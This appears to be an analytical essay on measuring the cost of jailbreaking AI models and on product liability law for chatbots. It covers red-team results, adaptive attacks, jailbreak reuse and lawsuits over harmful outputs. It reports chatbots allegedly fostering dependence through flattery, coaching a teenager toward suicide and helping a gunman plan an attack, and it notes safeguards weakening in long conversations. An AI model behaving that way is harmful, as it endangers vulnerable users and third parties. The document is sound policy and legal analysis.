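No attack worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI uses the rule of three to give a lower bound on the cost of jailbreaking them. After 1,000 random combinations failed, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. Someone trying combinations at random should therefore expect to need at least 330 or so to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. Timm and colleagues put the cost of that search at more than $14,200.

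This bound applies only to random searches through FAR.AI's collection, so a different kind of jailbreak could still cost only $100 to find. The figures for Grok and Gemini are upper bounds. Those attacks succeeded, so the best attack on each model costs someone with the same tools about that much or less. The gap between $58 and $14,200 is good evidence that the same search is far harder on some models than on others, but it doesn't show how much the best attack on Fable 5 would cost.

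The most important omission is adaptive attacks, in which a person or program repeatedly changes an attack based on the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left these out because each one requires its own search against the live model, which would have been too expensive across so many combinations and requests. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, on which fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The results therefore probably overstate the robustness of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the most.

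Other evidence supports this suspicion. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concludes that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". The study appeared in June, before Anthropic added another filter to Fable 5 and before FAR.AI tested it, so the results needn't conflict. But they show why a report of "none found" has to describe the search.

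FAR.AI allows for this in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably elicits help with weapons or cyberattacks. Other developers already use publicly described defenses that stop these attacks, so a model that fails is less secure than it could be. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the list, so passing is a poor basis for declaring it secure.

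### When the cost changes

Attack cost would be a simple measure if every attacker had to start from the beginning. In practice one person can find a jailbreak and thousands can copy it. If finding it costs F, using it costs c, and n people share it, the average cost per person is

F/n + c

If a jailbreak costs $14,200 to find and $1 to use, 1,000 people who split the cost of finding it pay $15.20 each. AISI's 10-minute result is a real example of reusing an attack, because somebody else had already found and published the vulnerability. Smart card evaluators account for this by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its use. A report on a model could do the same by stating how long the jailbreak took to find and how long a novice would need to apply it.

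Automation makes attacks easier to discover. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when a model found the attack in 60 hours. Once programs also do most of the searching for jailbreaks, measuring attacks in expert hours will understate what attackers can do, and measuring them in dollars will be more informative. The dollar cost will fall as attackers' tools improve, even if the safeguards stay the same. Cryptographers prepare for such progress by leaving a margin. Full AES, for example, has three more rounds than the version in Anthropic's attack. A safeguard that an expert can defeat in seven hours has little margin.

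Attackers can also choose their target. If several models can give the same help, the cost of getting it is the lowest cost among them:

min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₘ)

By FAR.AI's averages, an attacker who wants help that all four models can give would pay about $58, no matter how good Fable 5's safeguards are. The figure for biology is much higher, because the random search found no universal jailbreak in that area on any of the four. The formula counts only models that are good enough for the attacker's purpose, so if only the strongest model can do what the attacker wants, its safeguards determine the cost. According to AISI, good protection on the most capable models can also delay the spread of a dangerous ability while governments and others prepare for it.

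Unlike the designers of HAWK, the developer of a hosted model can often repair it after an attack. In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and it lifted the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with the problem, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The security company F5 reports that Anthropic's new filter blocked the technique in more than 99% of the company's tests, though it also flagged some legitimate coding requests. Such a repair removes much of what attackers gained from their search, but it may not last, because attackers can reword a jailbreak while keeping the idea behind it. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of their public examples because they expected developers to have blocked the originals.

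Larger improvements can come with a new version. In August, a separate security index from F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. A later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third. An attack cost therefore needs a date and a version number, and buyers shouldn't assume that an earlier ranking still holds.

A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly may be able to use it for a long time, while a jailbreak posted on a public forum helps more people at first but is easier for the developer to find. Outside researchers could help by reporting the jailbreaks they discover. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reports that developers listen to these researchers but dispute how serious the findings are and don't guarantee to act on them. OpenAI and Anthropic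 were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. With open-weight models, even a perfect report doesn't let the developer fix the copies people have already downloaded.

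## Product liability judges by foreseeable use and misuse

The designers of HAWK withdrew it before it had harmed anyone. A product liability case usually starts later, after someone has been injured and wants compensation from the maker. One injury is enough to open a case, even if millions of others have used the product safely, but the injured person wins only if the court also finds that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

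US law recognizes several kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's plans, such as a crack in one machine out of a million. A design defect is in the plans themselves, so every unit has it. Missing or inadequate warnings can also make a product defective.

A low failure rate doesn't protect the maker from a claim about a manufacturing defect. If one soda bottle in ten thousand explodes, the bottler is liable for the injury. A hosted language model has no faulty units in this sense, because its users share the same parameters. If one user in a million gets a dangerous answer, the model could have given that answer to anyone who sent the same prompt. A claim about the answer therefore fits best as a design defect claim, and courts have found design defects much harder to define than manufacturing defects.

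### Two tests for a defective design

The leading California case began on a building site in Santa Cruz in August 1970. The regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift, had called in sick because he thought it was too dangerous to use the loader for that day's lifts. Ray Barker, who had used the loader only a few times, took his place. He was raising lumber on steeply sloping ground when other workers thought they saw the load tip and shouted at him to jump. He did, and falling lumber seriously injured him.

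Barker's experts testified that the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers, arms that reach to the ground to steady a machine. The manufacturer's experts replied that the loader didn't need outriggers on suitable ground, that seat belts would slow an operator's escape, and that Barker had misused the machine. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use, and the jury found for the manufacturer.

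In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California reversed that judgment and set out two tests. A design is defective if it fails either.

- **Consumer expectations:** the injured person shows that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, either in its intended use or in another use that the maker could reasonably foresee.
- **Risk-utility (or risk-benefit):** the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then fails to show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

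Both tests concern the product, not the manufacturer's conduct, so a company that took reasonable care can still be liable. This is called strict liability. But the court said it did not want to make manufacturers the insurers of everyone their products injure.

### What ordinary consumers expect

The consumer-expectations test works best for products and accidents that jurors understand from everyday life. In one case, a bus passenger thrown from her seat in a sharp turn claimed the bus should have had a grab bar within reach. She offered photographs of the interior but no expert testimony, and the California Supreme Court held that this was enough for a jury to consider her claim.

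The same court limited the consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Terri Soule claimed that when another car skidded into her Camaro, a badly designed wheel mounting let the front wheel collapse and crush the floor against her feet. The court held that jurors can't judge from ordinary experience how a wheel bracket should behave in a particular collision, and that they must use the risk-utility test when a claim depends on such technical questions. The trial judge had wrongly let the jury use the consumer-expectations test, but this didn't change the result because the trial had focused on the technical evidence, so Soule kept her award of $1.65 million.

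A claim can depend heavily on which test applies. *The consumer expectations test does not apply to a toddler's operation* (Axelrad, 2026) describes a claim against Tesla by a mother who had left her car parked with its doors open and the key fob inside. Her two-year-old climbed in and drove the car into her. She relied on the consumer expectations test, but a California appeals court held in March 2026 that it did not apply. Surprise at an unusual event, such as a toddler driving a car, does not establish a commonly accepted minimum of safety.

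When the consumer expectations test does apply, a product's average performance hardly matters. The manufacturer may not use expert evidence to argue that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, so it can't defend a shocking failure by showing how rarely such failures happen. Low public expectations don't protect it either, because California treats consumer expectations as a minimum, and a product that meets them can still fail the risk-utility test. A power mower with an unguarded opening could be defective even though any buyer could see the danger. By the same reasoning, a developer could not escape liability in California just because everyone knows that chatbots sometimes fail.

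About half of US states have abolished or restricted the consumer expectations test in favor of a risk-utility test, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024). Critics consider the consumer expectations test vague and easy for juries to misuse, while supporters think it best serves the law's aim of protecting injured people.

### Comparing the design with a safer one

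Under the risk-utility test in *Barker*, a jury may consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, what that design would cost, and what disadvantages it would have for the product and its users. The last factor matters because a safety feature can create new dangers. Moving a car's fuel tank might prevent an explosion in one kind of crash but make injuries more likely in other, more common kinds.

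The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements, which courts can choose to follow. Under section 2(b) of its 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and if not using that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe".

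Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, trace this rule to a formula for negligence by the judge Learned Hand. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of an injury without it and L the size of the loss, failing to take the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

For a safeguard that prevents only some injuries, P has to be the amount by which the safeguard would reduce the probability of injury. The jury therefore considers one specific change to the product. In their jury instructions, the New Jersey Courts quote a legal scholar who calls this the "micro-balance" question of whether the maker was right to leave out a particular feature. They add that a better alternative doesn't automatically make the chosen design defective.

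Courts could instead compare the total benefits of a type of product with its total harm, and hold makers liable if the harm is greater. Twerski and Henderson report that American courts have never imposed liability on a whole category of products in this way. *Barker* left open whether a very dangerous product can be defective when no safer design is feasible. Under section 2(b), the injured person normally has to propose a safer design.

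Commentators disagree about how widely courts follow section 2(b). Twerski and Henderson, who drafted the Restatement, say that in the overwhelming majority of states a design claim reaches a jury only with plausible evidence of a reasonable alternative design. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) says that the 1998 Restatement has not gained widespread acceptance. Part of the disagreement is over how to count a court that cites the older Restatement but still demands evidence of a safer design. California differs in practice because it makes the manufacturer prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

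### Why a low injury rate is not a complete defense

Suppose a product has 10 million users and seriously injures one user in a million each year, at a cost of $5 million per injury. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year would halve the number of injuries. Without it, the product causes ten injuries a year, or $50 million of harm. With it, the harm prevented each year is

10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.5 × $5,000,000 = $25,000,000

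The safeguard prevents $25 million of harm for $10 million, so a jury that accepted these figures could find the design defective without it. The manufacturer could truthfully say that 99.9999% of its users come to no harm in a given year, but the injury rate is only one input to the calculation. The result also depends on the number of users, the size of each loss, and the cost and effectiveness of the safeguard. The table shows how the result changes when one or two of these inputs change.

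| Change to the example | Injuries a year without the safeguard | Harm prevented | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | $25 million | $10 million |
| 1 million users | 1 | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| One injury per 10 million users | 1 | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| One injury per 10 million users, with 100 million users | 10 | $25 million | $10 million |
| The safeguard also blocks legitimate uses worth $20 million | 10 | $25 million | $30 million |

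The safeguard is worth its cost only in the first and fourth cases. In the fourth, users are injured at a tenth of the rate in the original example, but there are so many of them that the safeguard still prevents more harm than it costs. This assumes the safeguard costs $10 million however many people use the product, which is plausible for a change that engineers make once. A filter that checks every message costs more as traffic grows. If the safeguard cost $1 per user, it would prevent $2.50 of harm per user at the original injury rate but only 25 cents at the lower one.

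A company that looks only at the average can also miss a cheaper safeguard. If all ten injuries happened to the 100,000 users who were children, a version for children alone at $1 each would cost $100,000 and could prevent the same $25 million of harm. The overall injury rate would be a poor reason to reject a parent's proposal for that version.

The same arithmetic limits what a maker must do. Five injuries a year remain after the first safeguard. A second that halved them again for $20 million would prevent only $12.5 million of harm, so leaving it out would not make the product defective under this test. A company can therefore lose a case over a product that injures one user in a million, yet win if its product injures users far more often but nobody can show a better way to make it.

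Real juries don't have such exact figures, and they weigh the factors without having to assign each a dollar value. The injured person must also prove causation. In *Soule*, the court held that a maker is not liable if the accident would have caused the same injury without the defect. A safeguard that halves injuries would have helped only five of the ten people injured each year. Each of the ten would need evidence about their own accident, because the average shows only an even chance that the safeguard would have helped, and US civil courts generally require more than an even chance.

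### Cars are not made to crash

General Motors once argued that it had no duty to protect people in collisions, because collisions are not an intended use of cars. In February 1964 Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when it crashed head-on, and the impact drove the steering shaft back into his head. He claimed that a better design would have prevented or lessened his injuries, not that the steering had caused the crash.

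General Motors replied that a car's intended use does not include collisions, even foreseeable ones. Another federal appeals court had accepted this argument in 1966 and left it to legislators to require that cars be safe in collisions. The trial court agreed with General Motors and dismissed Larsen's claim, but the Eighth Circuit reversed the dismissal in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). It reasoned that cars are made to travel on roads, where collisions are foreseeable, so a manufacturer must use reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the steering was defective, so it decided that the duty existed but not whether General Motors had breached it.

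This became known as the crashworthiness doctrine. Lawyers call an occupant's impact with the inside of the car the "second collision", and the maker is responsible for the additional harm that a defect causes in it. If a crash would have caused $200,000 of injuries in a well-designed car but caused $1 million in the actual one, the maker is responsible for the $800,000 difference. The Supreme Court of California considered such a case in *Daly v. General Motors*, where a door latch allegedly opened on impact. The driver's family argued that with a sound latch he would have stayed in the car and survived, though perhaps with injuries.

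The doctrine prevents a carmaker from excluding crashes from the assessment just because most trips end without one. It doesn't require a car to protect its occupants in every crash. The *Soule* court wrote that no ordinary consumer can reasonably expect a car to stay intact in any and all accidents. An AI developer that tested only ordinary conversations would be in a similar position to a carmaker that tested only ordinary driving.

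The comparison to car crashes is weaker for jailbreaks, because a crash is usually an accident, while a jailbreak is a deliberate attempt to get around a safeguard. The closest rule for jailbreaks is the one about misuse.

### Misuse, alterations and crimes

A maker must allow for misuse that it should have expected. *Barker* criticized the trial judge for mentioning only the loader's intended use, because the jury might have thought that nobody intended an inexperienced worker to operate the loader. A maker can foresee that somebody will send a beginner to replace a sick colleague, even if its manual forbids this.

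Misuse is foreseeable if a sensible maker would expect it from some users, even if it is uncommon. To be liable, the maker must also have had a reasonable way to guard against it. How easy the misuse is can help show whether both conditions are met. A jailbreak that takes ten minutes with instructions from a public forum is easier to foresee than one that takes a team of specialists a month. But courts do not have to apply a fixed number of hours or dollars, as a laboratory does when it rates a safe.

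An injured person's own carelessness can reduce their compensation without defeating the claim. California has separate jury instructions on the fault of the injured person and the fault of others, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*. In *Soule*, the jury found Soule partly at fault, but found that her fault had not caused the injuries she sued over.

A maker is generally not responsible for a danger that someone else creates by later altering the product in a way the maker could not have foreseen. The *Soule* jury had to find that the defect existed when the car left the manufacturer's possession. If a factory owner rebuilds a saw to run at three times its original speed and the blade shatters, the maker can cite the change as a defense. That defense is weaker if workers remove a guard that makes the saw almost impossible to use, because the maker could have expected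 them to remove it.

A crime by a third party can also break the chain of responsibility between a product's maker and the victim. US courts are less likely to accept this defense if the maker should have foreseen the crime and designed against it. The maker of an ordinary kitchen knife is not liable for a stabbing, since the knife worked as it should and a knife that could not cut would be useless. The maker of a door lock that opens with a light tap can't so easily blame the burglar, because people buy locks to keep burglars out. An AI developer's safeguards against dangerous requests are like the lock, since they are meant to stop misuse. The developer would have a stronger defense if defeating the safeguards took great skill.

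### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market after that date, while the old rules continue to apply to earlier products. However, a software update that substantially changes an earlier product can bring that product under the new rules.

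The directive settles an old dispute by defining software as a product, whether people install it on a device or use it over the internet. Its recitals, which explain the articles and help courts interpret them, name AI systems as an example and treat their developers as manufacturers. Liability does not depend on fault and covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A discriminatory answer or a breach of privacy does not by itself lead to liability under the directive, though other laws may apply. Many outputs that a red team would count as failures therefore could not support a claim under the directive.

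Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but the standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular buyer believed. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- how the maker presents the product
- its reasonably foreseeable use
- its ability to go on learning after release
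- cybersecurity requirements
- the needs of the people for whom the maker intends it

A product is not defective merely because a better product or a later update is on the market. Releasing a model that is harder to jailbreak would not, by itself, prove that its predecessor was defective.

Recital 31 extends foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's loss of concentration or the predictable behavior of children. It also says that a maker can't make a defective product safe just by listing its dangers, so a notice that a chatbot may give harmful answers would not be enough on its own. But Recital 46, which concerns obvious malfunctions, says foreseeable use includes use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A developer could cite this to argue that a criminal's jailbreak falls outside foreseeable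 use.

Recital 32 is more helpful to victims. It says that a manufacturer whose design allows a product to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm from that behavior, so "we didn't know that it would do that" is a poor defense for an AI developer. Under the same recital, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, for example if the product doesn't meet safety-relevant security requirements. This doesn't make every vulnerability a defect. If it did, all software would be defective, just as every language model fails the strictest standard for reachable behavior.

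Once a court has found a defect, the maker can't reduce its liability by blaming a third party who contributed to the damage. Article 13 states this rule, and Recital 55 applies it to third parties who exploit a security weakness. Suppose a stranger takes control of a home robot and uses it to injure the owner, and a court finds the robot defective because strangers can easily take control of it. The maker owes the owner full compensation, even though the stranger committed a crime. If the owner had negligently ignored a security update that would have prevented the attack, the court could reduce the compensation or refuse it. For a chatbot, it would therefore matter whether the person who got around the safeguards was also the one harmed.

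Makers have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, though member states can remove this defense for some products. The relevant period lasts until the product leaves the maker's control, which for a hosted model may be years after release. A developer might use this defense for a new kind of attack, but hardly for the existence of jailbreaks in general, since AISI has found them in every system it has tested. Makers also remain liable if software under their control lacks the updates needed to keep it safe.

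Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. A company that removed the safeguards from an open-weight model and sold the modified model could thus be liable for it. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software.

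### Information, answers and chatbots

The directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper published by Krone. If a chatbot's answers were mere information, its developer could argue that product liability does not cover them either.

The European Law Institute, an independent body whose earlier proposals influenced the directive, distinguishes information a system only displays from information it generates. In its example, a social media user posts a recipe for a horseradish poultice, a home remedy for a skin disease, but mistypes the application time as eight hours instead of eight minutes. A reader who follows the recipe suffers skin damage. If the platform's AI only displays the post, the case is like that of the newspaper. If the AI writes the recipe itself from several sources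 and gets the time wrong, its own function has caused the injury, and the platform can be liable. The institute reaches the same conclusion if the AI has wrongly learned to show only the recipes with the longest treatment times.

This line is sensible, but chatbot outputs will often be close to it. A chatbot may quote a web page exactly, summarize it with one mistake, or repeat a paragraph the user has just typed. By the institute's reasoning, exact repetition should usually count as display, while new instructions would be the product's own output. A quotation could still lead to liability if the system had selected it badly.

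The institute also considers whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the directive doesn't cover services as such. It compares driving your own car with taking a taxi. A driver chooses the car, decides when to start it, steers it and checks where it has gone. Someone who uses a chatbot likewise chooses it, decides when to use it, types the prompts and is the first to assess the answers. The institute therefore concludes that a companion chatbot that encourages a lonely user to commit suicide is clearly a product. This reading is not binding, and the institute calls its test tentative until the Court of Justice rules.

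Even then, national courts would have to decide what safety the public is entitled to expect from such a chatbot. The institute warns against treating every harmful result as a defect, because software errors are largely unavoidable and the law does not require absolute safety. It also reports a dispute over whether courts may compare risks and benefits under Article 7. If they cannot, a calculation like the one with 10 million users might matter little in Europe, and an injured person might not need to propose a safer design.

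The claimant normally has to prove the defect and that it caused the damage, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's model. Courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if proving it would be excessively difficult. The company can rebut these presumptions.

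Causation remains hard to establish when a person acts on what a chatbot wrote. A user's suicide may result from a chatbot's encouragement, bullying at school or both, and the final act is the user's own. The directive has no rule for dividing responsibility among such causes, so the outcome may differ between member states.

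## Court disputes over outputs the user worked to obtain

Every chatbot answer depends on both the model and the prompt, so a company sued over an answer can argue that the user is responsible for it. OpenAI has argued this in cases about a teenager's death, copied newspaper articles and song lyrics. Many such cases are at an early stage, when a ruling doesn't establish what happened. The judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

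### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for homework, became his confidant and then coached him toward his death.

According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family alleges that OpenAI already had technology that could identify dangerous conversations, redirect users to help and alert human reviewers. The family says the company used it to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, the family has a ready example of a safer design. However, cutting off a conversation about suicide is riskier than blocking a song lyric,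 because a person in distress may have nobody else to talk to.

The family also points to how often suicide came up in the conversations. Fortune (2025) reports that Raine mentioned it 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages with self-harm content. The first two figures suggest that ChatGPT did more than repeat what he typed. They are weak evidence that it encouraged him, because chatbots write long answers and a referral to a crisis line also mentions suicide.

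In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Raine had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that people he turned to had ignored him. In a passage of the filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that if anything could be called a cause, it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

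Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI cited terms of use that forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone to bypass its protective measures or use it for suicide or self-harm. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also says Raine worked around its safety filters and disguised his intentions. The Raine family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

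A user can break a company's rules in a way the company expects. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, presumably because it expected some users to ask for them. This makes it difficult to call such use unforeseeable, though it doesn't prove that a better safeguard was available. The claim that the user disguised his intentions is a stronger defense, but its strength depends on what he had already told ChatGPT. An innocent explanation is less credible if he had said earlier that he was suicidal.

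OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. This is evidence that the safeguards often worked, but ChatGPT could still have given harmful answers at other times. A chatbot that responded safely to 99% of messages from a person at risk would still give about three unsafe answers in 300 messages. To decide causation, a court would need to know what the unsafe answers contained and what effect they had.

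The full conversations would help settle the dispute, but OpenAI submitted them under seal for privacy reasons. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family's complaint quoted selectively and left out necessary context. In December 2025 the company added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

OpenAI's other defense relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that generally protects online services from liability for information that others provide. A company loses this protection if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. This favors the family, since ChatGPT composed its own replies, whatever Raine did to prompt them. OpenAI would have a better argument about any passages that merely repeated his words.

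### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On the day the family sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In it, the company says that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Its example is a chatbot that correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages over a long time, gives an answer that violates the safeguards. Salmani and Lewis later measured a similar decline in three open-weight models.

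This statement complicates the misuse defense, because a person who sends hundreds of messages can seem to be attacking a safeguard when they are only lonely. OpenAI said the weakness could affect people in distress, and did not suggest that they had to do anything improper to encounter it. But the statement appeared four months after Raine's death. In it, OpenAI said it had learned of the problem "over time" but gave no date, so the family would need other evidence of what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT.

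Nine months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported 50% better performance at giving safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gives no starting rate, so the share of safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The update also gave ChatGPT short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without these notes.

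The families could cite these results as evidence that a safer design was feasible, with little downside for ordinary users. Courts often refuse to treat later improvements as proof of earlier fault, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. But the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. OpenAI could still argue that the improvement was not feasible in early 2025.

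### The coordinated California cases

Raine's case is now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431, which lets one judge manage similar cases from different California courts. The proceeding began with 12 cases under San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which Judge Stephen Murphy signed on February 3. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam's father, Matthew Raine, and the plaintiff in another case opposed it. The order paused the cases until a coordination judge took over, and it did not address whether ChatGPT was defective or whether anyone had misused it.

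The lawyers who asked for coordination said their cases shared a theory of defective design. They allege that ChatGPT fosters unhealthy dependence through its lasting memory of personal details, humanlike displays of empathy, flattery and constant availability. On this theory, the user doesn't have to work to obtain a harmful output, because features present in every conversation draw the user toward it.

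One newer case fits that theory closely. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. If the family can prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that he sought out the harmful content. His chats also took place after OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, although the family's account may describe a different failure.

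In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the proceeding could grow from about two dozen cases to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By December 1 it had 33 cases, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

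According to Focal News, a central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. A ruling for OpenAI on this question would defeat the strict liability claims without deciding whether Raine or any other user had misused ChatGPT. The negligence claims could continue, because people can be negligent in providing a service as well as in designing a product.

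### Whether a chatbot app is a product

The best-known ruling on that question concerns a different chatbot, Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used the app, died by suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando, Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed.

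Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. At that stage she also declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

The distinction affects how much a user's effort matters. A defendant can respond to a complaint about a particular answer by saying that the user asked for that answer, but a missing age check is the same flaw whatever the user types. Families therefore have good reason to base their claims on memory, age checks and monitoring, and to use individual answers mainly as evidence of what those features led to. The distinction is hard to apply to features such as flattery, which is part of the design but also appears in the answers themselves.

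Conway's ruling does not bind California's courts, and Conway was a single trial judge ruling before anyone had tested the evidence. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that courts have differed over whether to treat such systems as products or services.

### Victims who never used the chatbot

A user's misuse is a weaker defense against a victim who had no part in it. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Her complaint has eight counts, including negligent entrustment, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Negligent entrustment usually means giving something dangerous to someone the owner has reason to think will misuse it, such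 as lending a car to a person who is obviously drunk.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

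Lawsuits over another shooting rely more heavily on what the company knew. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families of people killed and injured filed seven suits in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities even though it had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). If they prove this, OpenAI will have a harder time arguing that it couldn't have known. They would still have to show that it had a duty to report the account and that a report would probably have prevented the shooting.

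OpenAI's practice may influence how courts see that duty. In August 2025 it said that human reviewers examine conversations in which it detects plans to harm others, and that it may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. By promising such reviews, a company shows that they are possible, but it still has to decide which of many alarming messages describe a real plan.

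In a separate case over a murder-suicide, a federal judge allowed claims against OpenAI to proceed alongside a similar case in state court. The judge doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT's design had contributed to the deaths.

### Copied articles and song lyrics

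In copyright cases, the plaintiff is often the one who worked to obtain the output. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached 100 examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced long passages from its articles. The Times had prompted the model with the beginning of each article.

OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products. The company said the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts, with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use, and that ordinary people don't use ChatGPT this way. But the total number of attempts is a poor measure of how hard each copy was to obtain. If 20,000 attempts had produced 100 copies, each would have taken 200 attempts on average, which a simple program could make in minutes.

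In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed the newspaper's main copyright claims to proceed, including a claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. He found it plausible that users had obtained infringing copies and that OpenAI had reason to know. He did not decide how many attempts the newspaper had made or whether its methods were fair.

The extraction methods may matter more later, because OpenAI argues that training on the articles was fair use. US courts weigh several factors in deciding whether copying is fair, including its effect on the market for the original. If only a determined investigator can extract an article, few people will cancel their subscriptions and read it through ChatGPT instead. The model's typical outputs are therefore relevant to market harm, even though a single successful extraction can show that the model is able to reproduce an article.

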